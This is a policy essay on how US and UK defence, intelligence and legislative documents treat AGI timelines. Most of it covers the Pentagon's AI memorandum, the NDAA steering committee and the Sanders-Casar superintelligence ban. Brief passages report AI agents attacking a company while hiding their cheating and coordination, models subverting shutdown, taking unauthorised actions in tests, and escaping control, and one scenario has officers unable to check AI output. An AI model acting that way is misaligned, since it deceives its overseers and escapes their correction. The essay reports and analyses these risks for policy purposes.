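The Department of Defense published its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, although officials had cleared the text in June. It replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The new strategy treats AI largely as a result of good data management, and includes a pyramid with reliable data at the base, analysis in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top.

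The US Defense Department's 2023 Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy acknowledges that AI might not develop smoothly. It says the "nonlinear evolution" of these technologies and their expected spread create "unique foresight challenges, especially for resource planning", so the department will rely less on forecasts. The department plans to manage the technical weaknesses that come with wider use "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". It will also look for funding methods that let managers change course quickly, and review the strategy every year. The strategy does not assume any particular level of AI capability, but it explains why it avoids a forecast, which few strategies do.

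The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November 2025, though Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, gives the release date as 4 December. The strategy mentions AI in five places, none of which deals with how capable AI will become. Trump counts spreading American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", among the country's five core interests abroad. He also wants cheap energy to help keep America's advantage in AI, lists AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power", welcomes the Gulf states' support for American AI, and expects the Middle East to attract investment in AI.

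The strategy does make long-range forecasts on other subjects. It says that on present trends Europe will be "unrecognizable in 20 years or less". It also forecasts that the American economy, if it stays on a growth path, will go from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion "in the 2030s". That would take growth of about 6% a year to reach by 2030, or about 2% a year to reach by 2039. The strategy doesn't specify whether the figures allow for inflation, and if they don't, most of that range is ordinary growth. A government that expected machines to take over most intellectual work within ten years would probably have picked a bigger number or explained why it hadn't. But the figure appears in a passage about trade with China, and the government may have extended a trend without considering AI.

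AI has an even smaller part in the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), dated 23 January. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told DefenseScoop, in *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026), that AI appears once, "for factories, not warfighting". That sentence is about rebuilding the arms industry and gives AI as an example of the advances the industry should adopt. DefenseScoop counted more than 70 references to technology in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 in the 2018 one. Pettyjohn objects that the strategy's priorities drive investment, so leaving out technology "cedes the innovation race". She thinks the administration is betting that America can out-produce China, which has more shipyards and a larger industrial workforce.

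The Pentagon ordered its entire force to become "AI-first" two weeks before it published the National Defense Strategy, which, read alone, suggests that the department had lost interest in AI.

### The newest model within 30 days

That order is in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, dated 9 January. Hegseth predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". This is a strong claim with a rough date, and it comes close to predicting transformative AI for the military. But like the prediction in NSPM-11, it concerns AI's effects, not its abilities, so it is not a commitment to a timeline for those abilities.

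Hegseth set up seven projects, including swarms, AI agents that help manage battles, better simulations, and access to leading models for three million military and civilian staff. Each had to show results to its first users within six months. He also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the forces to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He wrote that models were improving "every day" and that the department could not work with ones that were months or years old.

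The 30-day rule is the closest thing to an implied forecast in the four defence documents. Rewriting purchasing rules to get each new model within a month suggests that the department expects new models to be noticeably better. But the rule would make sense even if progress levelled off in 2028, well short of AGI. Part of the reason for the hurry is to catch up. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasised that the department has long used too little AI.

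Hegseth writes in the memorandum that moving too slowly is a bigger risk for the department than "imperfect alignment", but it is unclear what he means by alignment. An AI researcher would take him to mean that fielding a model that doesn't quite do what its makers intended is better than waiting. But officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about speed and cycle times, so he may have meant only that commanders shouldn't wait for everyone to agree. If he meant the models, the Pentagon has officially ranked a central worry of AI safety below delay. Apart from this sentence, the memorandum contains almost nothing on whether a model might pursue aims of its own. Its one test of a model's character is a benchmark for "objectivity", meant to exclude ideological tuning, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where staff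 must remove obstacles. Someone who expected AGI within a few years would probably have worded the sentence more carefully.

### Planning around what exists

A defence strategy ranks threats for the people who write the budget. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* notes that the January strategy gives structure to the budget for the 2027 fiscal year (October 2026 to September 2027), which the administration was preparing for early February. A project usually needs a cost, a supplier and some evidence that it works to get into such a budget, and AGI has none of these.

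The AI strategies follow the same logic. Hegseth wants staff to redesign their work as if "current AI technology" had existed when they first designed it. The U.S. Navy's plan for an "AI-first" fleet is to pick the most promising AI projects, evaluate them quickly and expand the successful ones. The 2023 adoption strategy told officials to first use whatever another part of the department already had, then to buy, and to build something new only if neither option met the need.

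An AI tool that works now can help soldiers now, and a force that gets used to it improves the data, networks and training it would need for any later system. Officials who buy in small steps also lose less when a forecast turns out wrong.

The logic works badly if AI changes a great deal between writing a budget and spending it. About 20 months separate February 2026 from the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The British scenarios report of June 2026 uses two rates of progress, under which the software tasks that AI can complete would become about seven or about 90 times longer in that time. Software tasks are not military work, and the faster rate may not last. Still, even a sevenfold increase could turn a program budgeted for as an assistant into one that does whole projects alone.

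Hegseth's memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring modular systems, so that a unit can swap in a better model without replacing everything around it. Modularity doesn't help when a better model changes what the unit needs. Suppose a headquarters buys a planning tool in which AI drafts options and officers check them. After a few updates, the drafts are too complex for the officers to judge. The tool still runs and officers use it heavily, but their checks are no longer a safeguard. Hegseth ordered staff to measure use, speed and effect on missions, but these measures would not necessarily reveal the problem.

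A more basic weakness of the 30-day rule is that the clock starts only when a company releases a model to the public. A developer that built AGI might use it internally for months, or share it only with a few partners, as the executive order of June 2026 encourages for models with strong hacking ability. Military users could then fall far behind without anyone breaking the rule. A strategy could guard against this without predicting anything, by naming a few abilities, such as running a research project unaided, and requiring officials to reopen their plans when any model, released or not, shows one of them. None of the four defence documents does so.

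### China's goal for 2030

US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress. In 2023, the agencies warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. They thought emerging technologies would probably combine to produce breakthroughs, but didn't say which ones or how soon. The 2024 edition repeated the warning about norms in slightly milder terms.

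In the 2025 assessment, analysts judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". The date is the target in China's strategy, though anyone already worried about AGI could easily take it to mean that American intelligence expects something decisive to happen in AI by then.

The US intelligence judgement that China aims to become the most influential AI power by 2030 describes the Chinese government's goal and doesn't predict how capable AI will be. The date comes from a plan that China's State Council published in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That was more than five years before ChatGPT, so the date can't reflect the progress of recent models. The analysts also gave no odds that China would succeed and didn't describe what the leading AI would be able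 to do by then. China could reach the goal by selling modest models to a hundred countries, or miss it because an American company had built AGI in 2028.

The estimate still gives planners reason to expect China to devote money, talent and espionage to AI for the rest of the decade, however the technology develops.

### How analysts express likelihood

When American analysts write "almost certainly", the words carry a number. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, ties such phrases to ranges of probability:

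| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The 2025 judgement therefore means a 95% or greater chance that China has such a strategy. The British scale also assigns probability ranges to words, but the ranges differ, so "unlikely" means 25–35% on the British scale and 20–45% on the American one. The American scale does not include words such as "may" and "could", including the "may" in NSM-25's forecast.

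Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. They describe it as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst with thin sources can therefore judge an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

The agencies have used this language before to estimate when a rival would gain a technical capability. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, whose main judgements the government published, they wrote with moderate confidence (a rating of the evidence) that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They considered late 2009 the earliest possible date but thought it very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, judging that Iran was unlikely to be able to do so before 2013.

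An estimate of AGI could take the same form. For example, an analyst might judge, with low confidence, that there is a roughly even chance that a Chinese laboratory will have a model by 2030 that can run month-long research projects unaided. Because the scale exists for uncertain questions, uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the public assessments of 2023 to 2025 contain no such estimate.

Three other explanations are more convincing. First, the 2024 assessment concentrates on the most serious threats of the following year, which is a very short horizon for this subject. Second, AGI is much harder to define than a quantity of uranium, although an analyst can avoid the term by naming a specific ability, as in the example. Third, American intelligence agencies study foreign powers, and the companies closest to the frontier are mostly American. Estimating Chinese progress fits their job,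 but estimating when anyone will build AGI depends heavily on what is happening inside a few firms in California. No agency clearly has the job of finding that out and turning it into a forecast.

### Would a forecast be secret?

Any serious work on AGI by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies might be classified, so these documents may not mean that they ignore it. The law gives this argument some support. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains that since 2017 the defence secretary has had to give Congress's defence committees a classified strategy with an unclassified summary, and only the summary is public. According to CSIS, Congress asked for the classified document because public strategies had failed to set out trade-offs clearly, and it hoped that secrecy would encourage candour. But CSIS also found it unclear whether the Trump administration had produced a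 full classified version in 2026.

Hegseth's AI strategy also has a classified annex. It probably contains more projects, because he mentions it in a passage about "special initiatives" that the department must speed up along with the seven projects. It might also contain the reasons for them, including an estimate of Chinese progress. Intelligence agencies routinely keep far more secret than they publish, and the publication of the 2007 judgements on Iran was an exception.

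Officials may have a secret forecast, but if they believed it, it ought to affect what they do, and the public orders show little sign of one. The Pentagon told its staff to redesign their work around current AI, and it set its schedule by public releases. An administration with a secret estimate that AGI was likely by 2028 could have issued the same orders, either to hide the estimate or because the people who wrote them hadn't seen it. A simpler explanation is that no such estimate exists, or that one exists and gives low odds or low confidence. A secret forecast also wouldn't make the strategy more useful to the thousands of officers, contractors and allied planners who work from the public text, because a forecast they can't read won't change what they build.

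The Pentagon's published plans don't depend on AGI arriving and don't prepare for it. Critics claim more than this, but the public record isn't enough to show that nobody in the Pentagon has thought about the question. Congress's actions give some reason to doubt that a convincing secret forecast exists. Members of its defence committees are entitled to the classified strategy, and Congress still ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI. Legislators who had seen such a forecast would have had less reason to order this, though they may only have wanted to make existing work permanent.

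## How has the US Congress dealt with AGI?

The Pentagon's committee on future AI came out of more than two years of work in Congress, most of it study. In the autumn of 2023, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young invited company heads, researchers and campaigners to nine forums on AI. The Senate had also held a classified briefing for all its members, the first on AI alone, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). On 15 May 2024, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees.

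Members of Congress first asked what AGI is, then ordered the Pentagon to prepare for it, and later proposed a ban on any AI more capable than AGI. None of the main texts gives a date for AGI or superintelligence.

### What the senators wanted to know

The four senators in the Senate AI Working Group discussed AGI in the roadmap's section on national security. They acknowledged a "significant level of uncertainty" about general-purpose systems achieving AGI, and noted disagreement over its definition and threshold. They therefore encouraged committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and write a policy framework based on the results.

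This goes further than NSM-25 or the Action Plan, which don't mention AGI. But the text only "encourages" action, and the senators named no committee and set no deadline. The request is one item in a list, followed by an item on using AI to manage space debris. The senators also asked how likely AGI was without specifying a date, so a committee could have replied that it was 90% likely eventually, which would not help anyone decide what to buy this decade.

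In a less noticed passage, the senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring AI developed by adversaries, "including artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and asked committees to consider a law to ensure that this "long-term monitoring" continued. So in 2024, senators with access to classified briefings believed that the agencies were watching for foreign AGI, although the agencies' public assessments contained no estimate of when it might appear. The passage is some evidence that people in the agencies had considered AGI, even if they had not forecast it.

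The senators also asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with information about nuclear weapons. They wanted any future rules on risk to be based on what AI systems can do and to allow regular updates.

### Two reports from the end of 2024

The House of Representatives had its own bipartisan task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, arranged by subject, including privacy, energy, health care and farming. AGI is not one of the subjects, and the task force did not take up the senators' question about likelihood. It recommended an incremental approach because AI was changing too quickly for Congress to pass a definitive law, and this advice does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

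A month earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, had been much bolder. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

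The recommendation gives no date for AGI, but it implies that the commissioners expected a fairly short wait. They wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies the Pentagon's top priority rating, which puts an order ahead of other military orders. A government wouldn't normally give that priority to a technology it thought was decades away. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests a short wait, since that project produced a bomb in about three years. But its physicists knew roughly what a bomb required, while nobody knew what AGI would require. The commissioners may also have cared less about when AGI would come than about China getting it first.

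Congress did not set up the programme. Thirteen months later it gave the Pentagon a committee.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Rounds, one of the four senators behind the roadmap, proposed the forerunner of the committee on 31 July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The members would include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. Rounds gave them five jobs:

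- analyse the path of the models and technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs
- assess how far adversaries have got towards AGI
- analyse the military uses and implications of AGI
- write a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI, with ethical limits, measurable goals and ways to pay for it
- develop defences against an adversary's AGI

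Lawmakers put a version of this into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Congress passes such an act every year, so it can include provisions that might never get a vote of their own. By the time DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) appeared in December, negotiators from the two chambers had renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act became law on 18 December 2025.

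The committee's title no longer mentions AGI, but its mandate still does. Section 1535 makes the committee responsible for policies on the adoption, governance and risks of advanced AI, including systems approaching AGI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Lawfare describes the committee's job as forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries and planning generally for systems such as AGI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* adds that the committee will analyse the "trajectories and timelines" of advanced AI and AGI. The group counts the provision among its own policy wins, so it has reason to present the mandate generously.

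If these accounts are right, Congress has legally required the Pentagon's leaders to consider the question that their own strategies leave out. This is significant because a statute outlasts a change of president, and because the committee's members run the armed services and their budgets, so they can act on what they find. Their roles are also a weakness, since a vice chief who accepted a forecast of AGI by 2032 might have to accept that some of his own service's ships or aircraft were a poor investment. The committee could also meet its obligations by describing trends without giving a date.

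According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, hold a meeting every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. On that schedule the committee should have met about three times by early December 2026, but little about its work is public. Rounds's bill would have required the Pentagon to publish an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex. It would also have dissolved the committee at the end of 2027, leaving little time to watch a technology that may take much longer to arrive. The committee's report is due one day before the one from Trump's Super Intelligence Force. These two reports are the most likely places for the US government to state officially what it expects of AI and when.

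Congress had not finished the defence act for fiscal 2027 at the start of December. The AI dispute Lau and colleagues describe was over chip sales to China. Members of both parties wanted to add export controls to the act, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Such controls would matter more if AGI were close, but none of the proposals Lau and colleagues list mentions AGI by name.

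### From evaluating superintelligence to banning it

While negotiators worked on Rounds's proposal, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the first of two bills aimed at superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the energy secretary to run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Congress Docket's summary, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

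Hawley's bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and possibly modify itself to get around human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Matching people across most domains is the usual meaning of AGI, so the definition covers systems less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill went to the commerce committee on 29 September 2025 and has not reached the floor.

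The second bill came from the left of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had already asked the Senate in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

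The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined it as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" people's across a broad range of domains or tasks, AI that could easily be modified to have such abilities, or AI able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. By 23 September, according to the sponsors' press release (reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), the term meant AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

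The earlier version would have banned AGI. It might have covered some existing models, since "a broad range" of tasks is far fewer than most tasks. Under the later version, a system that only equalled people would not be superintelligence unless it could destroy or disempower humanity. That is a sensible change for a bill with this title. But the definition still sets a lower bar than Bostrom's, which requires AI to exceed people "greatly" and in virtually every field, and the quoted wording does not specify which people AI must exceed. If the comparison is with an average adult, the AI in the "continued" trajectory of the 2026 British scenarios, which matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, would fall just short of the ban by 2030. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, developers could legally build much more capable systems.

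### How the pause would work

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because a company can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it. The bill therefore also restricts systems well short of superintelligence.

The first is a pause on advanced AI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley's threshold, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The yearly adjustment is sensible because the same number of operations produces more capable models as training methods improve. Most outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore stop work on many ordinary commercial models, including some less capable than those people use today.

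The pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying an unreleased one. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. By The Standard's account, a company could presumably keep selling models it had already released, but it couldn't fine-tune them to correct dangerous behavior. The bill should have an exception for safety fixes if it doesn't already.

The bill sets no end date for the pause, which would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving a few posts empty, or help end it sooner by filling them quickly. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it.

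The second restriction bans what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call. Casar also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. These are better warning signs than a count of operations because they describe what a system can do. Two of them also match the signs in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

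Deception is the awkward item on the list because a regulator who read the word strictly could conclude that companies had already built systems with a forbidden ability. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their cheating and their coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors seem to expect that some systems will already have forbidden abilities, since they want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous ones, such as subverting shutdown commands. Nobody has a reliable way to remove deception from a large model, so approval could depend on how much deception the department would tolerate.

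Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals without a company behind them. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved in a violation. The department could also order a company to disable a system or disconnect it from the internet.

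A permanent ban on superintelligence makes sense however far off the technology is, just as a country can ban human cloning long before anyone can do it. But the immediate pause would cost American companies an enormous amount of money and might lose them their lead over China, which is hard to justify unless the next few generations of models could be dangerous. The sponsors make this kind of case in their press release, writing that in recent months people have learned that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, and that Congress must act "before it is too late". They do not estimate when that would be.

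Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged the objection that America should not stop without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would not depend on it.

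### The definitions compared

| Text | Term | Level of ability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | AGI | Not defined; asks committees to define it | Advice to committees |
| China commission, November 2024 | AGI | At least as good as people in all cognitive domains | Advice to Congress |
| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | AGI | Has the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Forerunner of section 1535 |
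| Hawley's bill, September 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds people across most domains, works alone for long periods, might modify itself to escape control | In committee |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | In committee |

AI labeled "superintelligence" doesn't always have to be more capable than AI labeled "AGI." The commission's definition of AGI is more demanding than either bill's definition of superintelligence, because the AI has to equal or beat people at everything. A company that built the AGI the commissioners wanted in 2024 would violate the law that Sanders and Casar proposed in 2026. Hawley's definition of superintelligence requires only the general ability in Rounds's definition of AGI, plus independence and perhaps a way to escape control.

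Rounds's phrase "with the potential to" match human intelligence is also vague, since it could be read to cover almost every large model or none. In a criminal law, that would leave people unsure whether they were risking prison, but it does little harm in a bill that creates a study group, which can settle on its own definition.

Trump's name for AI doesn't affect these definitions, because his September order changes no statute. If Congress passed the ban, courts and regulators would use the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence, whatever agencies called AI in their letters.

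### What the election changes

The November 2026 election made Congress more favourable to the bill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who introduced the House bill with Casar, responded by asking her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidates.

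Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If passed, they would need the approval of the president, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, the Democrats would be 31 and 11 votes short even if all of them supported the ban. They are also four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. A ban or a long pause therefore looks very unlikely before 2029, whatever AI can do by then, unless many Republicans change their minds.

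Congress can hold hearings and create committees without the president's signature. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, has declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of a joint committee. He led the working group that asked committees to estimate the likelihood of AGI, and as majority leader he could press them for an answer. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions.

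A more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), may have better prospects. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The changes would cover the warning sign that the Action Plan left out and give Congress some evidence of how fast AI is improving, without requiring agreement on a definition of AGI. But her Republican co-author, Obernolte, who led the House task force in 2024, has not yet agreed to the changes.

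## What did the UK strategies of 2025 assume?

The Government Office for Science had already written about AGI in its scenarios for 2030 when Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, drew up its main strategies. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January 2025, together with a formal response from ministers. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) followed on 2 June and the *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) on 24 June. Outside reviewers wrote the first two, and ministers accepted nearly all their recommendations.

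### A bet on continued progress

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford writes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but that in his judgement experts "on balance, expect rapid progress to continue". This is firmer than the "may continue" of NSM-25 and close to what British officials wrote before the Bletchley Park summit. Clifford's statement doesn't specify what rapid progress would lead to. Koundouri and colleagues included the plan in their search of official texts and found that it did not address AGI.

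Clifford argues that the right policy hardly depends on forecasts of AI progress. If progress slows, Britain still gains from using the AI it has and from its investment in infrastructure and talent. If progress continues, having advanced AI at home could determine whether Britain shapes the future of science and work or leaves that to others. He concludes that underinvesting is much riskier than overinvesting, and calls this a "crucial asymmetric bet".

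The argument works well for planning reform and electricity connections, which keep their value for decades. It is weaker for computers, which age quickly. Clifford himself warns that the country will have to "run to stand still", so a government that bought early and then saw progress stall would own many outdated machines. If Britain invests only a little in the expectation of continued progress, it will lose little if progress stops, but it may also gain very little if progress continues.

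### Twenty times the computing power

The most concrete part of the bet is public computing power. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, at least 20-fold by 2030. He expected chips to improve enough that this would not cost 20 times as much. The UK government accepted the target in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) and promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the existing capacity.

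The government's target of a 20-fold increase in public computing power over five years means growth of a little over 80% a year. Caleb Withers, in a forecast for CNAS, expects the computing power used in the biggest training runs to grow about 700-fold in the same time. If he is right, Britain's public machines will be much further behind the frontier in 2030 than in 2025, even if the government meets its target.

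Clifford wanted them to have enough capacity to train several models a year, not to catch up. He expected public computing to be the smallest part of the country's supply, after private data centres in Britain and access to machines abroad. So the target assumes that researchers will need far more computing power, which is true in almost any future. It doesn't assume that the state should be able to build the most advanced AI itself, which a government convinced that AGI was close might have wanted.

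Clifford's plan for skills assumes a slower change. He wanted universities to help train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. Ministers agreed, and gave autumn 2027 as the date for their work with universities on new degrees. A student who began a three-year course then would graduate in 2030. Even in the slowest scenario that officials published in June 2026, AI writes nearly all code by that year. Those graduates may still be in demand, because someone has to decide what the code should do. But the government's response does not discuss the possibility that AI will do much of the work they trained for.

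### A stake in the leading companies

Clifford's last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI", according to Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*. Ministers agreed to create a body that would support "national champions at the frontier of AI". It would offer them computing power and possibly public data, help them bring in talent from abroad, and introduce them to the security services.

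The reason ministers gave is the closest their response comes to a forecast. They wrote that a small number of frontier companies were "set to wield outsized global influence" and that Britain had a "window of opportunity" to secure a stake. Ministers apparently thought that the leading companies would soon be hard to join or influence. That could happen because AI becomes enormously powerful, or because one or two firms corner an ordinary market, as happened with search engines. The passage therefore shows urgency about market position but is only weak evidence of an expectation about AGI, which the response doesn't mention.

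In his foreword to the response, Starmer called AI "not a technology that is coming" but one already changing lives, citing shorter hospital waiting lists and potholes spotted sooner. A prime minister promoting a growth plan has good reason to emphasise benefits that voters can see. But someone who read only this foreword would have little idea that other British officials were writing about systems that might escape human control.

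### From AI safety to AI security

In January, ministers agreed to maintain and expand the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute, as they still called it. Clifford had described that work as testing models, "foundational safety" and "societal resilience". Ministers also promised to consult on a law to address the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and intended to put the institute on a statutory footing.

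The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the National Security Strategy that June, ministers called it the world's largest government team dedicated to AI security and placed it alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. The description of the institute no longer includes foundational safety or societal resilience. In their wider AI agenda, ministers listed building trust and managing economic disruption under understanding security risks. They did not repeat the promise of a law on the most powerful models.

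The National Security Strategy doesn't mention loss of control, but the institute's new name probably isn't the reason, because the January response came before the renaming and doesn't mention it either. The institute also kept working on the subject. It helped to write the 2026 scenarios, which include loss of control, and counted the unauthorised actions that models took during tests that July. The renaming seems to have changed how ministers described the risks more than what the institute's staff studied.

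### A force for 2035

The Strategic Defence Review has the longest horizon of the three documents. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, General Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill wrote it. They considered the security context up to 2040 and judged their proposals affordable over ten years. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) quotes the review's central vision, that Britain will be "a leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035.

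The Strategic Defence Review 2025 says technology is developing "faster than at any time in human history". Its evidence comes mostly from the war in Ukraine, where drones now kill more people than traditional artillery, according to the foreword by John Healey, then the defence secretary. The House of Lords Library's summary describes a proposed force that would combine people and conventional equipment with autonomous systems, AI, data and digital networks. Healey described drones and AI as "complementing the 'heavy metal' of tanks and artillery". The plan is to adopt existing technology much faster and more widely, which would make sense even if AI improved little after 2025.

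The equipment will last longer than the period the vision covers. Healey committed the government to building up to 12 attack submarines, with yards able to finish one every 18 months. At that rate, 12 would take 18 years. Submarines are useful because they are hard to find, and whether they can still hide in the 2040s depends partly on how good machines become at picking faint signals out of noise. Nobody knows how good they will become, but a government can reasonably build the submarines anyway, because not having them would also be a serious risk.

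The reviewers allowed for speeding up their plan in response to turbulent world events or a crisis in which the country had to mobilise. Healey promised a Defence Investment Plan for autumn 2025 that would leave room to "seize new technology opportunities". By June 2026 the government had not published it and was still promising to do so "shortly", although its policy was for procurement to be "measured in months, not years".

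### Transformative AI, in brackets

The *National Security Strategy* uses the term "transformative AI" once, in brackets. It states that the leaders in technology could achieve "technological predominance", especially if they gain a "first-adopter advantage" in promising fields "such as transformative AI". It doesn't define the term or estimate when such AI might arrive, and it doesn't mention AGI, although the *National AI Strategy* of 2021 did.

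The country's main security document assumes, though only in brackets, that a lead in transformative AI could change the balance between states. It also assumes that the advantage goes to the first country to adopt such AI, which need not be the first to build it. That is a convenient assumption for a country with few frontier developers of its own, and it may be wrong. If the builder keeps its best system to itself for a year, nobody else can adopt it first.

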